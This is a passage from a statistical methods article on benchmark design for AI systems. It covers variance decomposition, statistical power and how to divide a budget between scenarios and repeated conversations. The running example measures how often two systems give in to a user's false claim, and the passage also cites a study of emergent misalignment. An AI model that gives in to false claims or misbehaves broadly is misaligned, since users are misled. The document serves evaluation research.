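A team has to estimate these quantities before it can plan a benchmark, and for that it needs a pilot with at least two conversations per cell. Let p̂ be the share of a cell's R conversations in which the system gave in. The obvious estimate of the variance in that cell, p̂(1 − p̂), is too small on average, because p̂ comes from the same few conversations and so lies closer to them than the true rate does. Multiplying by R / (R − 1) removes the bias exactly. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* uses these estimators:

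- within-cell variance = average over scenarios of p̂(1 − p̂) × R / (R − 1)
- between-scenario variance = variance of p̂ across scenarios − within-cell variance / R

The subtraction is necessary because observed rates differ between scenarios even when the true rates are identical, just as ten fair coins tossed twice each will rarely all show exactly one head.

Suppose A goes through 50 pilot scenarios twice. It gives in both times in 9 scenarios, once in 12 and never in 29, for a total of 30 concessions in 100 conversations. The within-cell variance estimate, p̂(1 − p̂) × 2, is 0.5 in each of the 12 mixed cells and zero in the others, so its average is 12 × 0.5 / 50 = 0.12. The variance of p̂ across the 50 scenarios is 0.153, and subtracting 0.12 / 2 leaves an estimated between-scenario variance of 0.093.

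The analyst estimates ω² the same way, by taking the difference p̂_A − p̂_B in each scenario, calculating the variance of these differences, and subtracting the sum of the two within-cell variances divided by R. Skipping the subtraction is a serious error because ω² is often small compared with the term subtracted. With two conversations per cell, the uncorrected estimate for A and B would average 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.16, four times the true value. Wang tested the correction on MATH500 with five answers per question. Without it, the estimate was off by about 70% even with 2,000 questions, because adding questions does not remove this bias. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate the variance between tasks without the correction. Omitting it makes little difference with 64 runs per question but would matter in a small pilot.

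These estimates are differences between two noisy quantities, so they can be negative even though a true variance cannot. This happens when the true variance is small and the observed rates are closer together than chance alone would usually put them. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* tested small pilots by estimating the components from two or three runs on half of its programming problems, and the estimated between-problem variance was positive in all 2,800 trials. The pilots' intraclass correlations differed from those measured on the other half by about 0.1 on average, and most of that error came from the choice of problems.

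Those results are encouraging for a single system on a benchmark where most of the variance lies between problems. Estimating ω² for two similar systems is harder. In a pilot with 50 scenarios and two conversations per cell, the standard error of the estimate for A and B would be about as large as the true value of 0.04, so a negative estimate would not be unusual. Five conversations per cell would roughly halve the standard error.

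A team that gets a negative estimate of ω² should not plan with ω² = 0, because that would imply the systems differ by the same amount in every scenario, so one scenario with enough conversations would be as good as 200. A value towards the upper end of what the pilot allows is safer.

With one conversation per cell (R = 1), variance between scenarios cannot be separated from variance within them. Every p̂ is 0 or 1, so p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, and the factor R / (R − 1) is undefined. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of the size needed for benchmarks scored by language models, used three runs per cell for this reason. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how sensitive models are to changes in a prompt, used one run per version of each question, so its estimate of that sensitivity includes any run-to-run variation.

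A single run per cell still gives a valid standard error for a comparison, because the variance of the observed differences across scenarios contains both ω² and the 0.24. However, the analyst can't tell how much additional conversations per cell would help.

Estimates will also be wrong if the pilot mixes groups with different averages. If a team pools scenarios about two behaviours, one common and one rare, the difference between the behaviours will be counted as variation between scenarios. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which compares configurations of AI agents, avoids a similar problem by subtracting each task's average before pooling. In one comparison between languages in *Who Gets Named*, failing to separate the groups would have raised the design effect from 3.83 to 5.35.

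The number of scenarios in the pilot also matters. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of whether models encourage one-sided emotional attachment, estimated the variance between simulated users from only four personas and warns that the result is therefore uncertain.

### Variance in voice-agent conversations

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) contains one of the most detailed published variance decompositions for a conversational benchmark. The benchmark tests voice agents that handle calls about airline bookings, IT support and human resources, with another AI system playing the caller. The decomposition used four agent configurations, each run five times on all 213 scenarios. Two configurations chained separate programs for speech recognition, language and speech synthesis, and two used a single speech-to-speech model. For metrics that need a judge model, the judge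 scored each conversation three times.

Bogavelli and colleagues fitted a separate model for each metric and configuration, allowing the average to differ between the three domains. The table gives the lowest and highest share of variance across configurations. "Trial" is the variation between repeated conversations in the same scenario, and "judge" is the variation between repeated scores of the same conversation.

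| Metric | Scenario | Trial | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 8–26% | 42–57% | 30–38% |
| Conversation progression | 4–21% | 54–59% | 23–37% |
| Faithfulness to policy and facts | 21–42% | 40–65% | 14–21% |
| Speech fidelity | 0–21% | 69–80% | 10–28% |
| Transcription of key details (two configurations) | 20–26% | 68–72% | 6–8% |
| Authentication success | 12–30% | 70–88% | – |
| Conversation completion | 0–15% | 85–100% | – |
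| Task completion | 33–47% | 53–67% | – |
| Turn-taking | 7–22% | 78–93% | – |

Trial variance exceeded scenario variance on all nine metrics. The only exception among the individual configurations was GPT-Realtime-1.5 on faithfulness, where scenarios accounted for 41.9% of the variance and trials for 40.4%. The pattern was the opposite in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, where models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of problems. That study used short programming tasks and a low temperature of 0.3. In a long phone call, small random differences have more chances to change the outcome, and the simulated caller varies too. A team planning a behavioural benchmark can't assume either pattern.

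The large trial shares apply to single conversations. Running five trials per scenario cuts the trial part of the variance to a fifth and leaves the scenario part unchanged, so for task completion, differences between scenarios account for 71% to 82% of the variance of a configuration's average.

A second analysis pooled the four configurations and split the variance into scenario, model, model-by-scenario interaction and residual. The interaction measures how far some scenarios are disproportionately hard for particular models. It accounted for 4% to 18% of the variance, with a median of 11%, and was statistically significant in all 22 combinations of metric and domain that Bogavelli and colleagues analysed.

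For a typical pair of models, ω² is twice the interaction variance, because subtracting one model's rate from the other's combines two interaction terms. The interaction variance for A and B is therefore half of ω², or 0.02. In the same kind of analysis, that would be about 11% of the total variance, the same as the EVA-Bench median. On task completion, the metric most like a simple pass or fail, the interaction share was 12% to 14% and the residual share 47% to 58%. Those shares imply an intraclass correlation of 0.17 to 0.23 for the differences between two models, compared with 0.14 for A and B, so if anything the example understates how much the gap between two systems changes from scenario to scenario.

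## Why more conversations per scenario stop adding power

With 20 scenarios, the team comparing A and B cannot reach the customary 80% power for a claim about scenarios of this kind, however many conversations it runs. A test at the 5% level detects a difference when the measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference is δ and the standard error is SE, the measured gap has a roughly normal distribution around δ, so

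power ≈ Φ(δ/SE − 1.96)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With ten conversations per cell, the standard error is √((0.04 + 0.24/10) / 20), or 5.7 percentage points. The true difference of 10 points is 1.77 times as large, which gives a power of Φ(−0.19), or 42%.

| Conversations per cell (20 scenarios) | Conversations per system | Standard error (points) | Power |
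|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 11.8 | 13% |
| 5 | 100 | 6.6 | 33% |
| 10 | 200 | 5.7 | 42% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 4.7 | 56% |
| Unlimited | – | 4.5 | 61% |

Increasing the conversations per cell from one to ten triples the power. The next 40 add 14 percentage points, and any number beyond that would add at most five more. If the team instead spread 200 conversations per system over 200 scenarios, one in each, the power would be 76%.

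The normal approximation slightly overstates power for small benchmarks because it treats the variance as known. A t-test, which accounts for estimating the variance from 20 scenarios, would lower the 61% by another four or five points.

### The argument and its premises

The limit follows from three premises:

1. The claim is about a population of scenarios, and the N scenarios in the benchmark are an independent sample from it.
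2. The true difference between the systems varies from scenario to scenario, so ω² is greater than zero.
3. Repeating a conversation averages out only the randomness within a cell.

Given these premises, the variance of the measured difference, (ω² + 0.24/R) / N, falls towards ω²/N as R grows, but not below it. With unlimited conversations, the team would know the exact difference between A and B in each of its 20 scenarios. It would still have to estimate the average over all scenarios of this kind from only 20 differences, which have a standard deviation of 20 points.

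The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Each of them does fail in some circumstances.

The first does not hold for a fixed-set claim, so only the within-cell term remains and power approaches 100% as R grows. If the true difference in the team's 20 scenarios is 10 points, ten conversations per cell give about 82% power to detect it.

If the second premise fails and ω² is zero, the difference between the systems is the same in every scenario, and only the total number of conversations matters. About 189 conversations per system would give 80% power, and the team could run them all in one typical scenario. ω² is exactly zero for two copies of the same model, and it may be close to zero for a model before and after a minor update. It can't be zero for A and B. If B gave in exactly 10 points less often than A in every scenario, the two systems' rates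 would vary equally across scenarios, but A's rates have a standard deviation of 30 points and B's have one of 20. Even if the rates were perfectly correlated, ω² would be at least (0.3 − 0.2)² = 0.01.

The limit matters more the further ω² lies above that minimum. With 20 scenarios, power can reach about 99% when ω² is 0.01, so the limit has no practical importance. The maximum falls to 61% at 0.04 and to 32% at 0.09, which is the value if the two systems' rates correlated at only about 0.33. The second premise is nearly always true for two different systems, but a team still needs a reasonable estimate of ω² to know whether the limit matters.

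An estimate of zero for the clustering variance is weak evidence that the true variance is zero. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated yes-or-no scores with some clustering built in and fitted a standard mixed model to them. The software estimated the clustering variance at zero, so the analysis silently ignored the clusters.

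If the third premise fails, repeats can help either less or more than the formula implies. If a provider stores a response and returns it for an identical request, the repeats aren't independent, so they remove less noise. If a simulated user improvises new arguments in every conversation, repetition also averages out some of the variation between arguments. This raises the maximum power, but there is still a limit because the false claim stays the same in every repeat. ω² then measures only how the difference between A and B varies across false claims.

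### How many scenarios 80% power takes

To detect a difference 80% of the time, the true difference has to lie 0.84 standard errors above the threshold of 1.96, which makes 2.80 standard errors in total. Miller sets δ equal to 2.80 times the standard error and solves for the number of questions. In the notation used here, with σ²_A and σ²_B for the two within-cell variances and possibly different numbers of conversations for the two systems, the formula is

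N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/R_A + σ²_B/R_B) / δ²

The first factor is about 7.85. For A and B, with equal numbers of conversations, N = 7.85 × (0.04 + 0.24/R) / 0.01. At R = 1 this gives 220 scenarios. As R grows, the second term in the brackets approaches zero and N approaches 31.4, so the team needs at least 32 scenarios at any R.

| Scenarios needed | Conversations per cell | Conversations per system |
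|---|---|---|
| 220 | 1 | 220 |
| 70 | 5 | 350 |
| 51 | 10 | 510 |
| 40 | 22 | 880 |
| 32 | 312 | 9,984 |

The minimum of 32 is a poor target. Reaching 80% power with so few scenarios takes almost 10,000 conversations per system, and eight more scenarios reduce that to 880. A team that has written 25 scenarios and finds its power too low should write more of them before it considers any increase in R. (With a t-test, the minimum is 34.)

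The minimum also rises quickly as the difference gets smaller, because δ is squared. For a difference of 5 points, A and B would need at least 126 scenarios, and for 3 points at least 349. In Miller's example, with a 3-point difference, ω² = 1/9 and no randomness in the answers, the minimum is 969 questions, so Miller suggests that new tests should contain at least 1,000. That figure depends heavily on ω², which is almost three times as large in Miller's example as for A and B.

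If the number of scenarios is fixed, the same equation gives the minimum detectable effect:

δ = 2.80 × √((ω² + σ²_A/R_A + σ²_B/R_B) / N)

For the team's 20 scenarios, this is 33 points at R = 1, 16 at R = 10 and 12.5 with unlimited conversations. Miller gives a similar calculation for a test of 198 questions. Increasing the number of answers per question from one to ten reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points, and unlimited answers would reduce it only to 6.6. Most of the possible reduction in this example therefore comes from the first ten answers.

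### The same limit in psychology and medicine

Psychologists face this problem when a sample of people responds to a sample of words, faces or stories. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) extends their earlier *Statistical Power and Optimal Design in Experiments* (2014) to a wider range of designs. If the number of stimuli is fixed, adding participants raises power only up to a maximum, which can be far below 100%. Judd and colleagues note that this surprises many researchers, who assume that enough participants will eventually ensure adequate power.

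They illustrate this with an experiment in which every participant responds to two sets of stimuli, for example faces from two ethnic groups, and the true effect is half a standard deviation. They vary the number of participants from 4 to 4,096. When the stimuli account for 30% of the variance, the maximum power works out at roughly 20% with eight stimuli and 70% with 32. The other variances affect only how fast power approaches the maximum, just as the within-cell variance does for A and B. Real studies often have many more participants than stimuli. In one research area that Judd and colleagues cite, the average study had 80 participants but only 12 stimuli.

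They also point out that in nested designs, where each lower-level unit belongs to one higher-level unit (as each conversation belongs to one scenario), adding higher-level units necessarily adds lower-level ones, but the reverse is not true. Power therefore approaches 100% as a team adds scenarios, even with one conversation in each.

Medical researchers know this limit from cluster randomised trials, which assign whole groups (clusters) such as clinics or villages to a treatment rather than individual patients. Circumstances often fix the number of clusters, but each cluster can recruit more patients. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011) show in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* that the number of clusters in each arm must be greater than n × ρ, where n is the number of patients per arm that an individually randomised trial would need and ρ is the intraclass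 correlation. Otherwise, no cluster size is large enough. Campbell (2011), in *Further early references to sample sizes with fixed number of clusters*, traces parts of this work back to publications from 2000.

Hemming and colleagues apply the check to a trial of lay support workers who encourage new mothers to breastfeed. The region had 40 midwifery teams, so each arm could have 20. The trial aimed to detect an increase in breastfeeding from 40% to 50%, which would need 385 women per arm if women were randomised individually. Similar trials had found intraclass correlations between 0.005 and 0.07. At the lower value, 385 × 0.005 is about 2, and 20 teams per arm with 22 women each would be enough. At the higher value, the product is about 27, which exceeds the 20 teams available per arm, so the trial could not reach 80% power however many women each team included. The smallest increase it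 could detect would be about 12 points, which would take 189 women per team.

The same check works for comparing two systems on shared scenarios, where ρ is the intraclass correlation of the differences between them. If all conversations were independent, A and B would need 220 each. For this pair, ρ is 0.04/0.28 = 0.14. Multiplying 220 by the unrounded ρ gives 31.4, the same minimum number of scenarios as Miller's formula gives.

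Hemming and colleagues warn against lowering the assumed correlation when a design fails the check, because the resulting trial is likely to have too little power. A benchmark team can be similarly tempted to lower its assumed ω².

Hemming, Eldridge and colleagues (2017), in *How to design efficient cluster randomised trials*, describe a point of diminishing returns, the cluster size beyond which further observations add almost nothing. They advise that, when a trial targets the smallest difference that matters, no cluster should be larger than one arm of an individually randomised trial. For A and B this would mean at most 220 conversations per cell, which rules out the design with 32 scenarios.

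The experiment in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) shows how little power repetition can add. Language models revised their own harness, the program that connects a model to its task, and played the games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with each version. The experiment had 27 independent series of revisions, which correspond to scenarios here. The smallest average change it could detect with 80% power was 6.4 to 6.7 points, depending on the approximation. With unlimited repeats of every evaluation, that minimum would still be about 5.9 points, assuming the same run-to-run noise for every version. Evaluating each version ten times instead of once would cost about $145,000 more. A new experiment with 126 series would cost about $85,000 and, by Miller's formula, could detect a change of about 3 points.

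### False positives from a pooled analysis

A pooled analysis does not show the limit because its standard error keeps shrinking as conversations are added. For 20 scenarios with 50 conversations each, the pooled standard error for A and B is 1.9 points. A team that used it to plan would expect more than 99% power, while a valid test has 56%.

*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) uses the formula that leads to this error. It considers replacing human survey participants with model responses, which cost almost nothing, and proves that power never falls as the number of responses grows. In its example, 1,000 responses give a power above 99.9%. By the same formula, 100 would give about 52%. The theorem is correct for independent responses, but it has no term for questions or scenarios, so 1,000 responses to a handful of scenarios would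 not give that power for a claim about other scenarios.

Pooling also produces false positives. Suppose B gave in 30% of the time as well, with the same variances as A, and ω² were still 0.04. There would then be no difference to find on average, although each system would do better than the other in some scenarios. With 20 scenarios and 50 conversations per cell, the pooled standard error is √(2 × 0.21 / 1,000), or 2.05 points, and a pooled test reports a difference whenever the gap exceeds 4.0 points. The actual standard error is 4.7 points, so a gap that large is quite ordinary. It occurs in about 40% of such comparisons, eight times the intended rate. (If the correlation between the systems' rates stayed at 0.75 instead, ω² would be 0.045 and the false positive rate 42%.)

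The false positive rate of a pooled analysis would rise from about 6% with five conversations per cell to 11% with ten and 78% with 500. Adding scenarios while keeping 50 conversations in each does not help, because both standard errors shrink by the same factor. A pooled analysis of 200 scenarios would still give false positives 40% of the time, so fixing the problem requires a different analysis.

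*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) considers the extreme case of a model whose answers contain no randomness. Every rerun of a benchmark then gives the same results and adds no information, but a significance test that counts the reruns as independent will give an ever smaller p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the systems are equally good. Suppose one system does worse than another in six scenarios, does better in three, and ties in the rest. A one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.25. If each scenario is run ten times with identical results and the runs are counted as independent, the counts become 60 and 30, and the p-value drops to about 0.001. The paper therefore recommends averaging the repeats within each test item before testing for significance.

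*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, the tendency of models trained on narrowly harmful examples to misbehave more widely. It treats each prompt, with all its paraphrases and all the responses to them, as a single unit. In one of its sets of tests, counting responses separately would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold. The estimated rates would have been the same, so a reader could not have spotted the mistake from the rates alone.

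Less extreme clustering still makes the ordinary standard error too small. In another simulation, Mandujano Reyes generated tests with 250 groups of 8 to 24 related questions. The correct standard error of a model's score was on average 1.4 to 2.1 times the ordinary one, depending on the strength of the clustering and the size of the groups. An analyst who used the ordinary standard error to test such a score against a fixed value would get false positives about 16% to 35% of the time.

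### Repeated runs on 99 programming problems

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* measured the limit on real data. The study gave 16 models recent problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website, and ran each problem five times with each of two prompts. LeetCode's judge marked each program as accepted or not. One problem was lost for technical reasons, which left 99 problems and 15,840 runs. The summary figures exclude two models with inconsistent settings and use only the more detailed prompt.

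The study defines the variance ceiling as the factor by which unlimited runs per problem could reduce the variance of a score, compared with a single run. It equals 1 + (within-problem variance / between-problem variance). The median over models was 1.34, with a range from 1.05 to 1.71. Since the width of a confidence interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, unlimited runs could narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that would benefit most. The other prompt gave almost the same median, 1.29.

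For claims about new problems, the pooled interval was too narrow, and the correct interval was a median of 2.05 times as wide. For claims about the 99 problems themselves, the pooled interval was 1.96 times as wide as it should have been, because it counted stable differences in difficulty as random noise.

| 95% interval for GPT-4.1 | Width (points) |
|---|---|
| Pooled | 8.6 |
| For new problems of this kind | 18.2 |
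| For these 99 problems | 4.1 |

In simulations based on three of the models, the pooled 95% interval contained the true population rate only 60% to 72% of the time. Intervals computed by resampling whole problems contained it about 95% of the time.

The study also ranked the models and found that 12 of the 15 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable. A simple pooled test on the published pass rates, assuming 495 independent runs per model, separates the same three pairs, so the pass rates don't support the study's claim that this result comes from replacing pooled intervals with correct ones. The correct comparison gains precision because all models faced the same problems, and here that gain roughly offsets the precision lost by allowing for repeated runs of each problem. The unresolved ranking is better evidence that 99 problems are too few to separate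 models with similar scores.

The 14% is a poor guide to behavioural benchmarks. The models in the study usually got the same result on every run of a problem, so repetition had little variation to average out. The figure also applies only to the score of one model. For System A's average rate, unlimited conversations could reduce the variance by a factor of 1 + 0.12/0.09 = 2.3, making the interval about 35% narrower. For the difference between A and B, the factor is 1 + 0.24/0.04 = 7, which would make the interval 62% narrower. Five conversations per cell would make it 44% narrower.

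## Dividing a budget between scenarios and conversations

If only conversations cost money, running one conversation in each of as many scenarios as possible gives the most precise estimate of the average difference between A and B. If scenarios cost money too, it is usually better to run more than one conversation in each scenario, and the best number is often higher than you would expect from the limit on power.

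### When only conversations cost money

Let T = N × R be the number of conversations per system that the team can afford. Substituting N = T/R into the variance of the mean difference gives

(ω² + 0.24/R) / N = (Rω² + 0.24) / T

With T fixed, only Rω² changes, and it grows with R. The variance is therefore smallest at R = 1 if ω² is above zero, while every division of the budget gives the same variance if ω² is zero. A conversation in any scenario helps average out the randomness in the systems' replies by the same amount, but one in a new scenario also reduces the uncertainty from the choice of scenarios.

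With 200 conversations per system, the team has these options:

| Scenarios × conversations per cell | Standard error (points) | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 20 × 10 | 5.7 | 42% |
| 40 × 5 | 4.7 | 57% |
| 100 × 2 | 4.0 | 71% |
| 200 × 1 | 3.7 | 76% |

The last step adds only five percentage points of power, so a team that wants some repeats for other reasons can include them with little loss of power. It could run 160 scenarios and repeat 40 of them once, which also makes 200 conversations per system. Power would be 72%, and the team could estimate the within-cell variance from the repeated cells.

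Partial repetition of this kind matters more for fixed-set claims. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider 880 programming tasks with five planned runs each, where the target is the average over all 4,400 runs. If a model always gets the same result when it repeats a task, one run per task gives the exact average, but the evaluator can't know the results are consistent without repeating some tasks. With a budget of 1,100 runs, they ran every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time, then used the number of tasks whose two runs disagreed to calculate the confidence interval. For 15 of 16 model configurations, this interval was narrower on average than one from 1,100 runs drawn at random. The median reduction was 31%.

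Studies of human ratings involve the same choice between more items and more ratings per item, and their results conflict. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that one rating for each of n documents gave consistently more stable rankings than two ratings for each of n/2, as the proof predicts. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, for a fixed total number of responses, collecting as many as 100 per item can make a comparison between two models more reproducible.

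The second result probably depends on the metric. The proof applies to a plain average of outcomes, such as the average rate of giving in, but some metrics need an accurate figure for each item first. Suppose the team wanted to know the share of scenarios in which A gives in more than half the time. With one conversation per cell, a scenario where A gives in 30% of the time would count towards that share three times out of ten, although it never should. Repeating conversations would remove this error, but adding scenarios would not.

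### When scenarios cost money too

Someone has to write a scenario, check that the user's claim really is false, and discard it if it turns out to be unrealistic. Let c_s be the cost of a scenario and c_p the cost of a pair of conversations, one with each system. A budget M then pays for N = M / (c_s + R × c_p) scenarios, and the variance of the mean difference is

(ω² + 0.24/R) × (c_s + R × c_p) / M

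Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on R. One is ω² × c_p × R, which grows with R, and the other is 0.24 × c_s / R, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of conversations per cell is

R* = √((0.24/ω²) × (c_s/c_p))

If a scenario costs $20 and a pair of conversations costs $0.50, R* is √(6 × 40), or about 15. The table shows, for different values of R, what a $2,000 budget buys and how much the team would have to spend to reach 80% power.

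| Conversations per cell | Scenarios for $2,000 | Standard error (points) | Power | Cost of 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 5.4 | 46% | $4,510 |
| 5 | 88 | 3.2 | 89% | $1,575 |
| 15 | 72 | 2.8 | 95% | $1,210 |
| 50 | 44 | 3.2 | 88% | $1,620 |

Going from one conversation per cell to 15 leaves the team with a quarter fewer scenarios but roughly halves the standard error. Any value of R from 8 to 25 gives a standard error within about 4% of the minimum, so a rough guess at the costs is good enough. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* derives the same formula for the score of a single model and also finds little change near the optimum.

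A poor estimate of ω² does little harm to this choice either, because R* depends on its square root. If ω² were really 0.09, R* would be 10 instead of 15, and a team that had planned for 15 would have a standard error about 2% larger than necessary. The same mistake would affect the power prediction much more, since the standard error would be 3.8 points instead of 2.8.

The formula also gives the scenario cost above which a second conversation per cell is worthwhile. For A and B, this threshold is a third of the cost of a pair of conversations, or 17 cents here. A scenario that a language model generates and nobody reads may cost less than that, in which case R = 1 is right. Even a minute of checking by a person raises the cost above the threshold and makes the second conversation worthwhile.

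Running the conversations can also be the main expense. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate computers, ran each model once, as the older benchmark OSWorld had. *OSWorld-Pro* suggests that OSWorld used single runs because each cost up to thousands of dollars per model and because more than 300 independent tasks should leave little variation between runs. The cost is a good reason, but the number of tasks is a weaker one. With A's within-cell variance of 0.12, a score on 300 tasks would still vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, which is enough to reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

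R can differ between scenarios. Further conversations add nothing where A always gives in or never does, and are most useful where its rate of giving in is near 50%. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops repeating an item once its estimate is precise enough. In tests on nine evaluations of about 200 items, with ten answers planned per item, the tool would have saved 57% to 97% of the answers (59% to 84% where the outcomes were yes or no) and changed the scores by at most 2.2 points on a 100-point scale.

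Those savings are relative to a plan with ten answers per item, so they partly reflect how much repetition the plan contained. The full and shortened runs also used the same items, so their agreement is evidence about those items only. Stopping early is riskiest for rare behaviours, because a few conversations without a concession can look like a rate of zero. The tool therefore multiplies the estimate's uncertainty by five when the estimated rate is below 1%.

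### Evidence in favour of repetition

Measurements on real models strongly support repetition. Wang found that on MATH500, randomness in the answers adds about twice as much noise to a comparison as the choice of questions does. The ratio can be higher for closely related models. It was about six for two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues for agents to fix. Wang calculated that averaging 36 answers per issue would cut the standard error by about three quarters, so the same 500 issues could reveal differences about a quarter as large.

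Wang also tested a milder form of averaging on that pair. With one answer per issue, the two models differed by 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold. Averaging over five consecutive training checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. This increase almost exactly matches the factor of 2.1 that the variance formula predicts for five repeats.

For HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Wang gives typical figures for two models that each solve about half:

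| Analysis | Standard error of the difference (points) | Smallest significant difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 | 12 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired by problem, one answer | 4 | 8 |
| Paired by problem, averaged over many answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Averaging helps much more when the analysis is paired, because most of the remaining noise then comes from randomness in the answers. The figures in the last row imply an ω² between about 0.016 and 0.066, so the 0.04 assumed for A and B is typical of such comparisons.

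Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models on SWE-bench Verified ten times in each of several configurations, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within a configuration, the lowest and highest scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. The variation persisted at temperature zero, where output should in theory be the same every time. In one example at temperature zero, two attempts by the same model were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one searched for a particular piece of code and failed the task, while the other looked through the source code more widely and succeeded. A long conversation presumably gives two runs at least as many chances to diverge. In the voice-agent calls that Bogavelli and colleagues analysed, variation between repeats exceeded variation between scenarios on all nine metrics.

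Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, each agent needs nine runs to detect a 2-point improvement with 80% power, and 36 runs to detect a 1-point improvement.

There is similar evidence from psychology. *Power Contours* (Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed data from eight kinds of experiment, including reaction times, a gambling task and brain recordings, to see how power depends on both the number of participants and the number of trials per participant. In all eight, the standard deviation between trials for the same person was 1.3 to 16 times the standard deviation of true averages between people. In the comparison of A and B, the corresponding ratio of variation between repeated conversations to variation between scenarios is 2.4. Baker and colleagues conclude that the number of trials meaningfully affects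 power in commonly used kinds of experiment.

### Why this is compatible with the limit

These results all show how much repetition helps when the number of scenarios, questions or people is fixed. The fixed-budget proof instead compares repetition with adding new scenarios. When most of the noise comes from the systems' replies, the team needs many conversations, but conversations in new scenarios average out that noise as well as repeats do.

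Baker and colleagues' data illustrate this. A power contour is a line connecting all combinations of participants and trials per participant that give the same power. Multiplying the two numbers at different points on a contour gives the total number of trials needed at each point. The figures below are approximate readings from such contours.

| Experiment | Ratio of standard deviations, within ÷ between people | More people × fewer trials | Fewer people × more trials | Total trials |
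|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling task | 3.1 | 400 × 5 | 200 × 40 | 2,000 → 8,000 |
| Reaction times | 3.6 | 20 × 10 | 8 × 50 | 200 → 400 |
| Magnetic brain recordings | 8.1 | 400 × 20 | 200 × 60 | 8,000 → 12,000 |
| Electrical responses to flicker | 16.3 | 100 × 20 | 50 × 40 | 2,000 → 2,000 |

Testing fewer people never reduced the total number of trials. It quadrupled the total in the gambling task and left it unchanged only in the last experiment, where people differed least relative to the noise. An experimenter may still prefer to test fewer people, because recruiting one person can cost as much as running many trials. Baker and colleagues' online planning tool has an option that expresses the recruitment cost as a number of trials. Similarly, a $20 scenario costs as much as 40 pairs of conversations.

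Most of Baker and colleagues' experiments also repeated identical stimuli, such as simple striped patterns, so the number of different stimuli did not limit their power.

The case for repetition is therefore strongest where nobody can add scenarios. HumanEval, for example, has a fixed set of 164 problems. Reducing the standard error from 4 points to 1.5 by adding problems would take more than a thousand new ones, but repeating the existing problems achieves the same reduction.

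Bjarnason and colleagues' run counts also assume that the 500 issues stay fixed, so they apply only to improvements on those issues. A standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs corresponds to a within-cell variance of about 0.11 for each agent, or 0.225 for two, close to the 0.24 for A and B. If the standard deviation from the choice of issues is a sixth of that from the answers, as for Wang's closely related pair, nine runs give 72% power to detect a 2-point improvement on issues of this kind in general. If ω² is 0.04, power falls to 42%. For a 1-point improvement and 36 runs, power is 52% in the first case and 18% in the second.

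### Closely related systems

The value of repetition depends heavily on how similar the two systems are. In the table, the within-cell variances always total 0.24, while ω² varies. The first row uses the ratio Wang found for two models trained from the same starting point, the second is for A and B, and the third is for a less similar pair. R* is calculated at $20 per scenario and $0.50 per pair of conversations.

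| ω² | Standard error, 200 × 1 | Standard error, 20 × 10 | Standard error, 20 scenarios, unlimited conversations | R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0067 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 38 |
| 0.04 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 15 |
| 0.09 | 4.1 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 10 |

For the closely related pair, 20 scenarios with ten conversations each are almost as good as 200 scenarios with one. A developer comparing two checkpoints of the same model can reasonably put most of the budget into repeats.

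However, closely related systems usually differ by less, so the developer may need to detect a difference of 2 points instead of 10, and 80% power then takes at least 131 scenarios even with ω² at 0.0067. A small update can also affect some scenarios much more than others. If an update makes a system give in 40 points less often on medical claims, which make up a quarter of the scenarios, and changes nothing else, the average difference is 10 points and ω² is 0.03, nearly as large as for A and B. A pilot is therefore a better guide to ω² than the systems' shared ancestry.

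Wang's measurements also have limits as a guide to behavioural benchmarks. They all come from tests with right and wrong answers, and Wang leaves open whether the pattern holds elsewhere. There were exceptions even among those tests, such as models whose answers hardly varied. Wang's recommendation to average comes with two further warnings:

- Enough averaging makes any consistent difference significant, however small. If one model is right 60% of the time on every question and another 61%, sufficient repetition will separate them, so the analyst needs an independent standard for what counts as a meaningful difference.
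- The average may be the wrong quantity. Suppose one model is right 10% of the time on every question, and another is always right on half the questions and never on the rest. The second has the higher average, but a user who can check answers and try again will eventually solve everything with the first and only half with the second.

For A and B the average is what the team wants, as long as each user has one conversation about a claim.

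### Thirteen runs of 36 tasks

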